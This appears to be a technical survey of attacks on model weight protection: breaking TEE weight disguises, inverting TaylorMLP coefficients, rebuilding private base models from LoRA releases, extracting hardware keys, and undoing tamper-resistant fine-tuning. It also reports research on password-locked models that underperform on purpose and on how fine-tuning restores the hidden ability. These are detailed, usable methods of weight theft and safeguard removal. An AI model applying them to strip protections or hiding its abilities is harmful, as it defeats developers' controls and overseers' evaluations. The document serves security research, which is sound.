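ArrowMatch, the attack that Wang, Dong and colleagues published in 2025, matches each released column to the base column with the most similar direction, then rescales it to the base column's length. The attacker fine-tunes the assembled model on less than 1% of the original training data, using labels obtained by querying the protected model.

In tests on twelve combinations of model and task, against five schemes that use permutation and scaling, the attack matched at least 99.98% of columns correctly. On average, the stolen models reached 1.67 times the accuracy of the black-box baseline, compared with 1.70 times for an attacker with the undisguised weights. Fine-tuning the disguised weights without decoding them gave only 0.64 times the baseline accuracy, so the disguises do stop an attacker who doesn't try to undo them.

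TSQP did slightly better than the others, limiting the attack to 1.64 times. It trains the released weights to differ from the base model's, much as Anchor-Repulsive Fine-tuning does to defend against merging. Wang, Dong and colleagues explain that the developer can't move the weights very far from the base model's without losing accuracy.

ArrowCloak was their remedy. It creates a secret vector $v$ by adding up random multiples of the model's own columns, and then adds a different multiple of $v$ to each scaled column:

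$$\bar{w}_i = p_i\, w_i + q_i\, v$$

After this, a column pointed almost as far from its original direction as a random column would, and ArrowMatch fell to 1.10 times the baseline. They also argued that recovering the weights amounts to "learning with errors", the same cryptographic problem MergeBarrier's developers cited.

*Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (Liu, Ouyang and colleagues, August 2026) showed that this argument is backwards. To show that ArrowCloak is at least as hard to break as learning with errors is to solve, one has to prove that anyone who could break ArrowCloak could also solve learning with errors. Wang, Dong and colleagues had only rewritten ArrowCloak's equations to resemble that problem, and their version drops a scaling factor when it converts the weights to whole numbers. The resemblance isn't close either, because the standard problem uses independent random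 matrices, while ArrowCloak's matrices all derive from the same weights.

The scheme's proof was flawed, and the scheme itself was also breakable, because every column contains some multiple of the same $v$. Suppose two columns are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and the developer adds multiples of a vector along the third axis to get (1, 0, 20) and (0, 1, 30). The two now point almost the same way, and neither resembles its original. But anyone who notices that they share a large component along the third axis can delete that axis, leaving (1, 0) and (0, 1).

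ArrowRevelio, the attack by Liu and colleagues, finds the shared direction with a singular value decomposition, which identifies the directions in which a set of vectors varies most. Because $v$ is a sum of many columns, it dominates that variation. In the worst layer, the estimated direction was off by 0.032 degrees. The attack removes that direction from both the released and the base weights, matches their columns, and fits two numbers per column to undo the scaling and the mask.

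The attack matched at least 99.92% of columns on six combinations of model and task. In a test of judging whether film-review sentences are positive, the recovered BERT-Base model scored 91.86% and the original 91.63%, and they gave the same answer on 99.54% of the sentences. The attack took 11.5 seconds and used no training examples or queries.

Developers could add more secret directions, but each one adds to what the TEE must subtract. The table shows results for BERT-Base on the same task. The middle column follows from the operation counts of Liu and colleagues, who compare the TEE's correction with doing all the protected multiplications inside the TEE.

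| Secret directions | Cost of the correction (% of running everything in the TEE) | Agreement with the original after the attack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 99.54 |
| 64 | 12.5 | 95.53 |
| 128 | 25 | 90.02 |
| 256 | 50 | 74.43 |
| 512 | 100 | 48.05 |

Two unrelated models would agree about half the time on a question with two answers, so masking 512 directions does protect the model. At that point, though, the TEE might as well run the whole model. The attack still matched 99.98% of columns at that setting, but it lost the fine-tuning in the 512 of 768 dimensions that were masked, where it could only use the base model's values. *SLIM*, by Wang, Guan and colleagues, describes the same dilemma across existing schemes, judging them either slow or insecure.

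### Collapse: using several disguises against each other

Changing the disguise periodically helps an attacker, although many schemes do it to limit how long an attacker can study one version. Each low-rank mask hides a different small part of the matrix, so other versions expose the part that one version hides. Collapse (Zhou et al., September 2026) attacks the general form $(W+S+L)D\Pi$ by comparing versions.

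**Matching columns across versions.** The attacker takes $k$ columns from each of two versions and counts the independent directions in the combined set. If both sets come from the same $k$ original columns, the count is $k$ plus the directions that the two masks add. With 32 columns from each version and masks of two directions each, the count is 32 + 4 = 36, and it rises to 39 if three of the columns differ. The attacker starts with random sets, swaps columns one at a time until the count reaches its minimum, and then uses the same test to pair up individual columns, all without the base model.

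**Removing the low-rank mask.** The attacker takes four versions with the same column order and compares groups of columns from two of them. The groups have no original columns in common, so any directions they share must come from the masks. The other two versions have different masks, and together the two pairs determine each column completely. This leaves $(W+S)D$ with its columns in an unknown order.

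As in ArrowMatch, the attacker matches columns to the base model's by direction and adjusts their lengths. Entries that differ from the base model's by an unusual amount are probably part of the sparse mask, so the attacker replaces them with the base values.

**Fine-tuning.** The attacker briefly trains the result on at most 1% of the task data to correct the remaining errors.

Zhou and colleagues tested Collapse on four models, from ViT-Base (86 million parameters) to Qwen2.5-1.5B (1.54 billion). The tasks were sorting pictures into 100 classes (CIFAR-100), deciding whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI), deciding whether a sentence answers a question (QNLI), and judging the tone of film-review sentences (SST-2). In the table, "combined" means all four operations protected the model. The last column covers the stronger scheme they propose.

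| Model and task | Black-box baseline (%) | Collapse, combined (%) | Full access to the weights (%) | Collapse, stronger scheme (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Base, CIFAR-100 | 68.44 | 90.62 | 90.44 | 53.40 |
| BERT-Base, MNLI | 45.80 | 83.69 | 84.67 | 35.86 |
| BERT-Base, QNLI | 63.48 | 89.97 | 90.43 | – |
| BERT-Base, SST-2 | 58.20 | 93.36 | 93.16 | 59.97 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, MNLI | 66.41 | 83.40 | 84.38 | 66.99 |
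| Qwen2.5-0.5B, QNLI | 62.11 | 89.84 | 91.99 | 70.75 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, SST-2 | 51.17 | 92.38 | 94.14 | 66.94 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, MNLI | 72.36 | 89.28 | 91.41 | 74.74 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, QNLI | 67.58 | 92.26 | 93.75 | 67.48 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, SST-2 | 69.53 | 94.86 | 96.68 | 63.96 |
| Average | 62.51 | 89.97 | 91.11 | 62.23 |

The attack closed 96% of the gap between the black-box baseline and full access. Results for the individual schemes were slightly better, averaging 90.33% against ArrowCloak, 90.53% against TSQP, 90.54% against NNSplitter, 90.59% against TransLinkGuard and 90.63% against LoRO. The LoRO paper had reported a model-stealing score of 0.94 for its own scheme and at least 3.37 for earlier ones, but its tests did not include this attack.

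These accuracies come from single runs, so small differences mean little. Some stolen models even scored higher than the attacker with full access. Most of the text scores are whole multiples of 1/512 or 1/1,024, which suggests test samples of about 512 or 1,024 items, small enough that a difference of a point or two could easily be chance. Zhou and colleagues also reproduced only the way each scheme disguises its matrices, leaving out any other protections. These limitations don't matter much for a gap of 27 points.

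### How good are the black-box baselines?

These schemes are meant to leave an attacker who holds the device no better off than one who can only query the model, according to *No Privacy Left Outside* by Zhang, Gong and colleagues. Both attacks and defences are therefore measured against this black-box baseline, which looks unreliable.

Zhou and colleagues and Wang, Dong and colleagues both fine-tuned a public ViT-Base on about 1% of CIFAR-100. Zhou and colleagues got 68.44%, while Wang, Dong and colleagues got 44.08%. On MNLI with BERT-Base, Zhou and colleagues got the lower result, 45.80% compared with 56.48%. Such large differences at the same budget probably come from how each team trained.

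In one case the black-box attacker seems to have learned nothing. After training on roughly 670 labelled sentences, Qwen2.5-0.5B scored 51.17% on SST-2, where guessing gives about 50%. A competent attacker should be able to do better with a pretrained language model. If the true baselines are higher, the stolen models are just as accurate, but the disguised weights contributed less to them than the published ratios imply. A defence that merely matches the published baseline may then still be leaking something.

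### How much of the recovery is algebra?

An attacker can recover almost all of the hidden weights, at least when ArrowCloak protects them. Zhou and colleagues checked each stage of the Collapse attack on BERT-Base with MNLI, averaging three runs. Before any fine-tuning, the attack had matched every column across versions and to the base model, estimated the low-rank mask with 99.97% accuracy, and located the entries of the sparse mask with about 99% precision and recall.

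They don't report how accurate the model was at that point, so we can't tell from their results what fine-tuning added. ArrowRevelio never fine-tunes, so its results provide most of the missing information. In Liu and colleagues' tests on three classification tasks, two of the recovered models scored 0.23 points above the originals, and the third, a ViT-B/16 on CIFAR-100, scored 1.59 points below. Fine-tuning might have made up that difference.

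Fine-tuning does much worse without the algebra. Training on the same data gave 62.51% on average when it started from the base model but about 40% when it started from the disguised weights, because the disguise scrambles the knowledge stored in the base model.

The weights ArrowRevelio recovers contain the developer's fine-tuning, but it was uncertain whether those recovered by the least-squares attack on merge protection did. ArrowRevelio fits only two numbers for each 768-entry column and leaves the rest of the released column unchanged. If the fine-tuning is spread evenly across dimensions, the attacker loses about 0.3% of the fine-tuning's squared length.

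### What the attacker pays

At most 1% of the task data means a data ratio of

$$R_D \le 0.01$$

relative to the developer's fine-tuning. For SST-2, that is about 670 of 67,000 sentences. Relative to training from scratch, the ratio is far smaller. One per cent of MNLI is about 3,900 pairs of sentences, or perhaps 160,000 tokens. If pretraining took 2 trillion tokens, as in the earlier example, the ratio is about $8 \times 10^{-8}$. For ArrowRevelio, the data ratio is zero.

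Fine-tuning on 1% of the data also takes about 1% of the developer's fine-tuning computation, if the attacker and the developer make the same number of passes over their data. Running ArrowRevelio for 11.5 seconds costs less than one cent at $2 per hour for a graphics card. Collapse must take longer, because matching a matrix with 768 columns can require several hundred thousand tests. Zhou and colleagues don't report its running time.

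Disguising the weights gives the developer little benefit. On GPT2-XL, the ArrowCloak disguise cut the time per input from 23.3 seconds to 6.4, but an attacker who knows how it works can recover the weights almost as if the developer had not disguised them.

### A stronger disguise

Every attack so far depends on each released column coming from a single original column. Zhou and colleagues propose breaking that link with a scheme that releases

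$$\widetilde{W} = M_X^{-1}\,(W + L + S)\,M_W$$

$M_W$ replaces each column with a mixture of two columns, and $M_X^{-1}$ does the same to the rows. The TEE applies $M_X$ to the input, so $M_X$ and $M_X^{-1}$ cancel in the multiplication. The mixing matrices are mostly zeros, which keeps the work manageable. A prototype ran one block of BERT-Base in 903 milliseconds, compared with 923 for ArrowCloak.

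Against this scheme, Collapse averaged 62.23% over nine combinations of model and task, compared with 62.40% for the black-box baseline. Some individual results were much further apart, with Collapse 15 points below the baseline on CIFAR-100 and almost 16 above it on SST-2 with Qwen2.5-0.5B. An attacker who tried both methods and kept the better model each time would average 65.6%. The extra three points could come from a leak or from the weak baselines.

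A more serious problem is that Zhou and colleagues did not adapt Collapse to the new scheme. Collapse looks for single columns, so it fails when there are none to find. The researchers do not claim that the scheme is secure in general. ArrowCloak had a similar result in 2025, holding ArrowMatch to 1.10 times the baseline, but its protection lasted about a year. The new scheme also leaves a pattern that an attacker could look for. Apart from the masks, each released entry combines only four original entries, and the attacker can estimate all the originals well from the base model.

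### What the attacks depend on

All three attacks assume that the TEE is intact, which favours the developer. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) notes that TEEs are not designed to be secure against someone with physical access to the hardware, and describes TEE.Fail, an attack that intercepts traffic on the memory bus. The owner of a phone or a car has this kind of access. An attacker who can break the TEE may not need to work out the disguise.

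Only Collapse needs several versions of the disguised weights. A developer could prevent the attacker from getting them by never changing the disguise, but ArrowMatch and ArrowRevelio need just one version. Collapse also assumes that the sparse mask stays the same while everything else changes. Zhou and colleagues outline a variant for schemes that also change the mask, but they do not test it.

The public base model matters most. Liu and colleagues attacked a protected GPT-2 using another public model with the same architecture that someone had pretrained separately. Only 0.09% of columns matched correctly, and the recovered model scored 51.83%, no better than guessing. (The attacker can tell without any labels. With the right base, each column has one clear match, and with the wrong one it has none.)

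If no related model is public, the first two stages of Collapse should still work, since they only compare versions with each other. The attacker would then have the weights, but in an unknown order and at an unknown scale, probably with a few altered entries. Wang, Dong and colleagues suggest that even the simple schemes may adequately protect a model its developer trained from scratch. An attacker might work out the order from the data that passes between layers, but the TEE can disguise that data too, and none of the three teams tried this. Otherwise, the attacker would have to distill the model or pretrain a new one, both of which are far more expensive.

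This protection lasts only while the base model stays private. An attacker can save the disguised weights today and match them against the base model later if the developer releases it or someone leaks it.

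## What does it take to restore a model that was locked with a key or released in converted form?

Restoring a locked or converted model can cost a few cents or as much as training a new one, depending mainly on whether the published file still determines the missing weights. TaylorMLP publishes some weights in a converted form, and an attacker can solve for the originals almost exactly. An attacker can also recover a private base model from several fine-tuned versions of it. The weights of a properly encrypted network can't be computed from the file without the key, so an attacker who lacks it has to retrain the network, and may do better by starting from random weights.

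### Publishing a series instead of the weights

*Taylor Unswift* proposes TaylorMLP for developers who want to let users try a language model on the users' own private data before applying for full access. The public version gives the same answers as the original but runs slowly, while authorised users get the ordinary weights.

The conversion is the Taylor expansion that MergeBarrier applies to MLPs. For a single weight $w$ in the second layer, the published coefficients are

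$$\Theta_n = w\,\frac{\sigma^{(n)}(x)}{n!}, \qquad x = z_0 + b, \qquad n = 0, 1, \dots, N$$

Here $\sigma^{(n)}$ is the $n$th derivative of the activation function, $z_0$ is a published reference point and $b$ is the neuron's hidden bias. More terms make the answers more accurate but the model slower. Llama-3-8B needed $N = 4$ to match its original accuracy and took 4.3 times as long per token. Mistral-7B needed $N = 8$ and took 8.7 times as long.

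*Taylor Unswift* calls the conversion irreversible but gives no proof. Its evidence is two failed attempts to relearn the hidden weights from random values. In the first, fine-tuning on four sets of test questions left Mistral-7B with an average accuracy of 7.8%, compared with 46.1% for the original. Most of these questions are multiple choice with four or five options, so always picking the first option would score 20% or more, which suggests that something was wrong with the attack. The second attempt distilled Llama-3-8B and produced a model that repeated one meaningless word. Neither attack used the published coefficients, which are the obvious place to look for the weights.

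Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Provable (In)Secure Model Weight Release Schemes*, used the coefficients. As with MergeBarrier's converted MLPs, dividing one coefficient by another cancels $w$:

$$\frac{2\,\Theta_2}{\Theta_1} = \frac{\sigma''(x)}{\sigma'(x)}$$

The attacker can read the left side from the file. The right side depends only on a public function and one unknown number, $x$, which a computer can find by repeatedly correcting a guess. The attacker then divides $\Theta_1$ by $\sigma'(x)$ to get the weight.

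Suppose the activation function is SiLU, the hidden weight is 0.4 and $x$ is −0.5. SiLU's first derivative at that point is 0.260 and its second is 0.441, so the developer publishes $\Theta_1 = 0.104$ and $\Theta_2 = 0.0882$. The attacker calculates $2 \times 0.0882 / 0.104 \approx 1.70$, which is the ratio of the second derivative to the first, and finds that SiLU has this ratio only at −0.5. Dividing 0.104 by 0.260 then gives the hidden weight, 0.4. For some ratios more than one $x$ fits, and the attacker uses the remaining coefficients to identify the right one.

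Llama models should be even easier to restore. Their MLPs have no bias, so $x$ is $z_0$, which the developer has to publish for the model to run. An attacker can then recover each weight with one division.

Yang and colleagues ran the attack on a machine with 20 processor cores and no graphics card. They counted a weight as recovered if it was within 1% of the original.

| Model | Hidden weights | Recovered (%) | Time | Cost |
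|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | 28 million | 99.99 | 20 seconds | $0.01 |
| OPT-1.3B | 403 million | 99.76 | 1.9 minutes | $0.05 |
| OPT-6.7B | 2.15 billion | 99.88 | 7.0 minutes | $0.17 |
| Llama 2 7B | 1.44 billion | 100.00 | 5.3 minutes | $0.13 |
| Llama 2 13B | 2.83 billion | 100.00 | 9.5 minutes | $0.22 |

The few failures came from rounding errors, which grow when the attacker divides one tiny derivative by another. (OPT models normally use ReLU, whose higher derivatives are zero, so Yang and colleagues presumably substituted a smooth function. The Llama results don't depend on this.) The paper does not report the accuracy of the restored models, but errors this small should hardly affect it.

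The attack needs no data. Even if the processor performed a trillion operations per second, the attack on Llama 2 7B took only about $3.2 \times 10^{14}$ operations. Compared with the earlier example of a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 2 trillion tokens, the recovery ratio is

$$R_C \approx \frac{3.2 \times 10^{14}}{8.4 \times 10^{22}} \approx 4 \times 10^{-9}$$

Publishing fewer coefficients would not fix this. With only $\Theta_0$, the ratio trick fails, but Llama-3-8B's average accuracy also falls from 44.0% to 20.7%. Any version accurate enough to use contains at least two coefficients per weight, which are usually enough to solve for that weight.

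Yang and colleagues also argue that preventing weight recovery is too low a standard for a scheme like TaylorMLP. It is supposed to keep unauthorised use slow, so an attacker succeeds by getting the same answers faster by any means, such as storing the coefficients at lower precision. They propose a stricter test in which the attacker wins by matching the released model's outputs with less computation than that model needs.

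### Rebuilding a private base model from its variants

The attacks on merge protection and on-device models require a public base model. A developer who keeps the base private can still reveal it by publishing several fine-tuned versions. Horwitz, Kahana and Hoshen (2024) showed this in *Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models* for versions fine-tuned with low-rank adaptation (LoRA).

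LoRA leaves the original weight matrix $W$ fixed and trains two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, whose product is the update. The developer adds the update to the original and publishes only the sum:

$$W' = W + BA$$

A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix in Mistral-7B has about 16.8 million entries. If $B$ has 64 columns and $A$ has 64 rows, together they have about 524,000. The update then has rank 64, so it can change the layer's output in only 64 independent directions.

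An attacker can't tell from one release how much of $W'$ is the update, but can from several. The same is true of a table of numbers copied three times, with a different row changed in each copy. Any two copies differ in two rows, and comparing them doesn't show which version of each row is the original. With all three, at least two copies agree on every row, and the version they share is the original.

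Changing one row is a rank-one update. Real updates mix many rows, but the principle is the same. Subtracting one release from another cancels the base and leaves the difference between their updates, $M_1 - M_2$. The directions shared by $M_1 - M_2$ and $M_1 - M_3$ are those of $M_1$. In exact arithmetic, three releases would therefore be enough, provided their updates shared no directions.

Horwitz and colleagues' method, Spectral DeTuning, estimates the base by refining a guess, starting with the average of all the releases. It subtracts the guess from each release and keeps only the strongest directions of the difference as an estimate of that release's update. It then subtracts each estimated update from its release and averages the results to get a better guess. The method repeats these steps hundreds of times, allowing only a few directions at first and gradually adding more.

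The researchers tested the recovery method on 15 versions of Mistral-7B that they had fine-tuned. Twelve versions were enough to recover the base model when the fine-tuning had taught the model to follow instructions. After a further stage of training on human preferences, eight were enough, and the typical squared error per weight was about $10^{-22}$, compared with $10^{-10}$ for a fine-tuned version. The rebuilt model gave answers very similar to the base model's. Five adapters from a public marketplace were enough to rebuild the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5.

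These counts are probably higher than necessary. With five versions of an image classifier, the method succeeded when the updates had rank 16 and failed when they had rank 32. But five updates of rank 32 cover at most 160 of the 768 dimensions in each matrix, so the releases should still have contained enough information to find the base. Horwitz and colleagues expect later methods to need fewer releases.

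Spectral DeTuning uses no data and never runs the model. For Mistral-7B it took less than five minutes on a cluster of desktop graphics cards. Its matrix products add up to roughly $10^{16}$ operations, about a ten-millionth of what it takes to train a model of that size on 2 trillion tokens.

Mistral's base model was already public, so this experiment revealed nothing secret. Horwitz and colleagues did not know of any language model whose developer had published several LoRA versions while hiding the base. They also knew of no defence, though a developer can avoid the attack by publishing only one version. Fine-tuning every weight also defeats the method in its current form, because the resulting weight updates need not have low rank.

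### Networks that need a key

Other developers publish a network that performs badly unless the user's hardware supplies a secret key. Chakraborty, Mondal and Srivastava (2020), in *Hardware-Assisted Intellectual Property Protection of Deep Learning Models*, introduced a scheme, HPNN, that assigns one key bit to each of a set of neurons. If the bit is 1, the hardware reverses the sign of the neuron's input before applying the activation function. The developer trains the network with the key, so the weights work only with that pattern of reversals. Without the key, accuracy fell by 73 to 80 percentage points.

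Alam, Saha and colleagues (2020), in *Deep-Lock*, instead encrypt every weight after training. The scheme derives a separate key $k$ for each weight from one master key, combines the two bit by bit, and looks up the result in a substitution table $S$ taken from the AES encryption standard:

$$w' = S[\,w \oplus k\,]$$

*Device-Bind Key-Storageless Hardware AI Model IP Protection* (2022) reorders and encrypts weights with a key from a physically unclonable function, a circuit whose tiny manufacturing differences act as the chip's fingerprint. Dorfmeister, Ferrarotti and colleagues (2026) use such fingerprints to stop someone who copies a production machine from also copying the neural network inside it.

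MaungMaung and Kiya (2021), in *A Protection Method of Trained CNN Model with Secret Key*, scramble the input images instead of the weights. They train the network on images whose pixel values they have rearranged within small blocks, so the network works only for users who can rearrange their images in the same way. A block of 4 × 4 pixels with three colour channels has 48 values, which can be arranged in about $10^{61}$ ways.

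### Is a locked network better than random weights?

An attacker without the key can try to retrain the network. Alam and colleagues considered an attacker with 10% of the original training data. According to figures they quote from the HPNN paper, retraining with that data brought a network locked with HPNN to 82.43% accuracy on Fashion-MNIST (clothing pictures) and 78.53% on CIFAR-10 (photographs), each of which has ten classes. Networks locked with Deep-Lock did not improve beyond random guessing on either dataset. Alam and colleagues conclude that Deep-Lock, unlike HPNN, resists fine-tuning.

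This conclusion leaves out the attacker's simplest alternative, which is to discard the locked weights and train the same network from random ones. Deep-Lock does not report how well that works with the same 10% of the data. For Fashion-MNIST, 10% is 6,000 training images, and even simple classifiers with no pretraining usually exceed 80% accuracy with that many. The attacker would therefore get a usable classifier by starting over, and would have no reason to keep fine-tuning the locked weights, which Deep-Lock reports reaches only 10% accuracy.

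Deep-Lock's encrypted weights are probably a worse starting point for training than ordinary random ones. Training normally starts from small random numbers of a carefully chosen size. Encryption scrambles the bits that encode a number's size, so many of the encrypted weights may be extremely large, and training from there tends to fail. If so, the locked file is useless to an attacker without the key, and the recovery ratio is one.

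The same comparison makes HPNN look stronger. Its 82.43% on Fashion-MNIST is close to what an attacker could get without the locked weights. The CIFAR-10 result is harder to judge, because a carefully tuned network can get close to 80% from 5,000 of those photographs, but a small, plain one usually gets much less. *Evaluating the Security of Logic Locking on Deep Neural Networks* (Li, Zhao and colleagues) cites a more direct comparison from the original HPNN experiments, in which fine-tuning from a random wrong key took more computation than training from scratch. An attacker who knew this would train from scratch, so the recovery ratio for computation would again be one.

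The "10%" in these tests is a share of the developer's training data, not a recovery ratio. Suppose fine-tuning a locked network on 5,000 images gives 78% accuracy. If a network with random weights needs 20,000 images to match that, the recovery ratio for data is 5,000/20,000, or 0.25, and the locked weights saved the attacker 15,000 images. If the random network also needs only 5,000, the ratio is one and the locked weights saved nothing. A fine-tuning test cannot distinguish these cases unless it includes the random network.

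Locks that cover only part of a network are weaker, because the attacker can reuse whatever the developer left unchanged. *Device-Bind Key-Storageless Hardware AI Model IP Protection* found in its tests that encrypting more layers made fine-tuning less effective. *A Protection Method of Trained CNN Model Using Feature Maps* (2021) applies a key to the signals passing between layers. In most versions, fine-tuned networks were less accurate than the network with the correct key, but they reached its accuracy when the key was applied at the third or fourth layer, probably because the intact layers before that point gave the attacker a useful starting point.

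Developers have a practical reason to accept this weakness, since decrypting every weight takes time. To save time, SCCH, the Austrian research centre where Dorfmeister and colleagues work, encrypts only selected weights. SCCH (2024) identifies fine-tuning of partly encrypted networks as a major threat to this method.

Ordinary updates can also accidentally undo a partial lock. *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* tested earlier key-based schemes and found that after the owner fine-tuned a locked network for a new task, people without the key got between 76% and 93% accuracy. This is hard to reconcile with claims such as that of *AdvParams* (2021), which locks a network by slightly altering its parameters and describes this lock as robust to fine-tuning. The two may have tested different amounts of training.

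*Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* proposes AdaLoc, which removes a small set of important weights to serve as the key and confines all later updates to those weights. Without them, accuracy on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 was 1.02%, about the same as guessing. The paper suggests that a supercomputer might need millions of years to crack a network with several layers. But an attacker doesn't need the original weights and can look for working replacements by ordinary training. The rest of the network is intact, so a smaller key leaves fewer weights to relearn.

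### Finding the key instead

An attacker who owns an authorised device can query it and work out the key from its outputs, as Li and colleagues did for HPNN in 2024.

A neuron might compute ReLU of $2x - 4$ if its key bit is 0, and ReLU of $-(2x - 4)$ if the bit is 1. Both versions give zero at $x = 2$. At $x = 2.1$, the first gives 0.2 and the second gives zero. At $x = 1.9$, the first gives zero and the second gives 0.2. Because the attacker knows the weights, they can calculate where this turning point lies, move the input slightly to each side of it, and infer the key bit from which move changes the device's output.

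In a real network, the attacker has to find an input change that affects only one neuron in the layer. Li and colleagues find it by least squares and solve one layer at a time. Where no such change exists, they use training to guess the remaining bits and check the guess against the device. They recovered every key bit in all twelve tests, four of which are shown here.

| Network and task | Key bits | Accuracy with the key (%) | Accuracy with wrong keys (%) | Queries | Time |
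|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small fully connected network, MNIST | 128 | 98.1 | 7.5 | 444 | 0.35 seconds |
| LeNet, MNIST | 128 | 99.0 | 16.4 | 1,464 | 10 seconds |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 196 | 95.2 | 94.9 | 122,744 | 21 minutes |
| Vision transformer, CIFAR-10 | 196 | 98.9 | 98.0 | 95,808 | 112 minutes |

The queries need no labels. Answering all 122,744 queries for ResNet-18 takes less computation than one training pass over CIFAR-10, and training usually takes dozens of passes. (The attacker's own search adds to this.)

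However, the two larger networks lost less than a point of accuracy with wrong keys, so an attacker hardly needs the key for them. Chakraborty and colleagues presumably used far more key bits to get drops of over 70 points. It is unclear how well the attack works on keys that long. For ResNet-18, increasing the key from 128 to 196 bits more than quadrupled the number of queries.

An attacker can break some locks without a working device. *Attack on a PUF-based Secure Binary Neural Network* (2025) attacks a network whose key bits determine whether columns of weights are swapped. The attacker tries both values of one bit, keeps the value that gives slightly better accuracy on some test images, and moves on to the next bit. A 128-bit key would take about 256 tests, instead of up to $2^{128}$ if the attacker had to guess the whole key. Breaking a network trained on handwritten digits took a couple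 of minutes.

This works because a partly correct key gives a partly working network. MaungMaung and Kiya describe a similar search against their own scheme, in which the attacker swaps two positions in the pixel order and keeps the swap if accuracy improves. They note that the attacker can't be sure of finding the correct key without knowing how accurate the network should be. An attacker who only wants a usable network may not need the correct key.

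Deep-Lock should resist this kind of search, because changing the master key changes the keys of many weights at once. It may have a different weakness. Anyone who knows an original weight exactly can calculate its key by reversing the table lookup:

$$k = S^{-1}[w'] \oplus w$$

If the developer started from a public model and left some layers unchanged, the attacker knows the original weights in those layers exactly. The AES procedure for deriving keys can also be reversed, so a few neighbouring keys might reveal all the others. Alam and colleagues tested only fine-tuning attacks.

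*Preventing Distillation-based Attacks on Neural Network IP* (2022) points out that even a perfect key does not prevent distillation, in which an attacker with a working device trains a new network on the device's answers. Distillation requires a full training run, so finding the key takes far less work where it is possible.

### Locking the behaviour instead of the weights

A developer can also train a language model to ignore every instruction unless the prompt contains a key. *Taylor Unswift* describes this method, called key prompt protection, as an earlier alternative. The model's weights remain visible and unscrambled.

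In 2024, Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues trained language models to perform like a weaker model unless the prompt contained a password, to find out whether testers could uncover hidden abilities. Fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations often restored the hidden ability without the password. Training on one kind of task could also unlock others, even those locked with a different password.

This takes so little data because the model already has the ability and uses it whenever it sees the password. The attacker only has to teach the model to act as if the password were always there. An encrypted network's published weights do not perform the task under any prompt, so the examples have to teach the task itself. A few thousand images therefore get an attacker only about as far as they would with a new network.

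Suppose 50 demonstrations of 400 tokens each unlock a 7-billion-parameter model that its developer trained on 2 trillion tokens. With one pass over the demonstrations, the recovery ratio is

$$R_D = R_C = \frac{20{,}000}{2 \times 10^{12}} = 10^{-8}$$

compared with a ratio of about one for a fully encrypted network. The demonstrations do have to be good, because training on poor answers can teach the model to keep giving them. If the hidden ability is beyond what the attacker can demonstrate, those 50 examples may be hard to get. Greenblatt and colleagues found that reinforcement learning often worked in that situation, as long as the attacker could tell a good answer from a bad one.

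## How long do models trained to resist fine-tuning hold out?

Most models trained to resist fine-tuning hold out for between a few dozen and a few hundred training steps once someone other than their developers tunes the attack. (A step is one update of the weights on a small batch of examples.) A password-locked model gives way quickly because nobody trained it to withstand further training. Since 2022, researchers have tried to build in that resistance by repeatedly attacking the model during development and adjusting it until the attacks make little progress. Some have reported that fine-tuning the resulting model takes as many resources as training from scratch, but re-testing on language models has mostly failed to confirm this. Attempts to prove that a model is resistant have so far led instead to a proof of how easily an attacker can get around its defenses.

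### Simulating the attacker

The developer solves one optimisation problem inside another. In the notation of this report, the version in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* is

$$\min_\theta\; \lambda_1\, \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \mathcal{A}}\bigl[L_{\text{resist}}(a(\theta))\bigr] + \lambda_2\, L_{\text{keep}}(\theta)$$

Here $a$ is a simulated attack that fine-tunes the weights $\theta$ for $K$ steps and returns the new weights $a(\theta)$. $L_{\text{resist}}$ is low if the attacked model is still bad at the unwanted task, and $L_{\text{keep}}$ is low if the unattacked model is still good at everything else. The developer solves the outer problem of finding starting weights from which the attacker fails at the inner problem, which is to improve the model at the unwanted task.

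Calculating exactly how a small change in $\theta$ affects the result of 50 fine-tuning steps takes a lot of computation, so developers of large models approximate it by treating the attack as a fixed shift in the weights. If the attack moves a weight from 2.0 to 1.7, the developer calculates which way the weight should change at 1.7 and applies that change to the original value of 2.0.

The weak point is the set of simulated attacks, $\mathcal{A}$. A real attacker chooses the data, the optimiser, the learning rate (how far the weights move per step), the batch size, which weights to train and when to stop. The developer can simulate only a few combinations of these choices, and only in short attacks, because every outer update includes a whole attack. The objective does not constrain the result of an attack unlike those in $\mathcal{A}$.

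### Early results on small models

Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Destructing Models*, proposed the approach and measured it against a randomly initialised model. For computation, their measure is the amount the pretrained weights save:

$$\mathcal{E}_{\text{compute}} = C_{\text{scratch}} - C_{\text{protected}}$$

Dividing this saving by $C_{\text{scratch}}$ gives one minus the recovery ratio, so their ideal of zero saving is a recovery ratio of one. They also defined a similar measure for data and tested only that one.

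The model was BERT-tiny, which has about four million parameters. It had to recognise people's professions from short biographies while resisting attempts to train it to recognise their gender. Henderson and colleagues replaced every pronoun with "they" or "their", because otherwise even a randomly initialised network learned to identify gender with over 90% accuracy from ten examples, so a pretrained model had little advantage to lose. A model trained to do as badly as possible on a question with two answers can also learn to be always wrong, which an attacker could exploit by reversing its answers. Henderson and colleagues therefore let the simulated attacker reverse them too.

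The test attacker got 50 trials to find good settings and could choose among them using the full evaluation set, which is more than a real attacker would have. The protected model still learned gender no better than a random network at any amount of data. Simulating 16 steps per attack was enough to protect against test attacks of up to 1,000 steps. An older method that removes the unwanted information without simulating fine-tuning made no difference. The test was fair, but it covered only one pair of tasks on a very small model, and the attacker used the same kind of fine-tuning as the simulation.

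Deng, Pang and colleagues (2024) studied image models in *SOPHON* and made the strongest claim in this line of work, that fine-tuning a protected model takes about as much work as training from scratch, or more. They simulated attacks of 50 steps with random learning rates and batch sizes. Their default settings, 800 rounds on three graphics cards, add up to 120,000 simulated steps for one small classifier.

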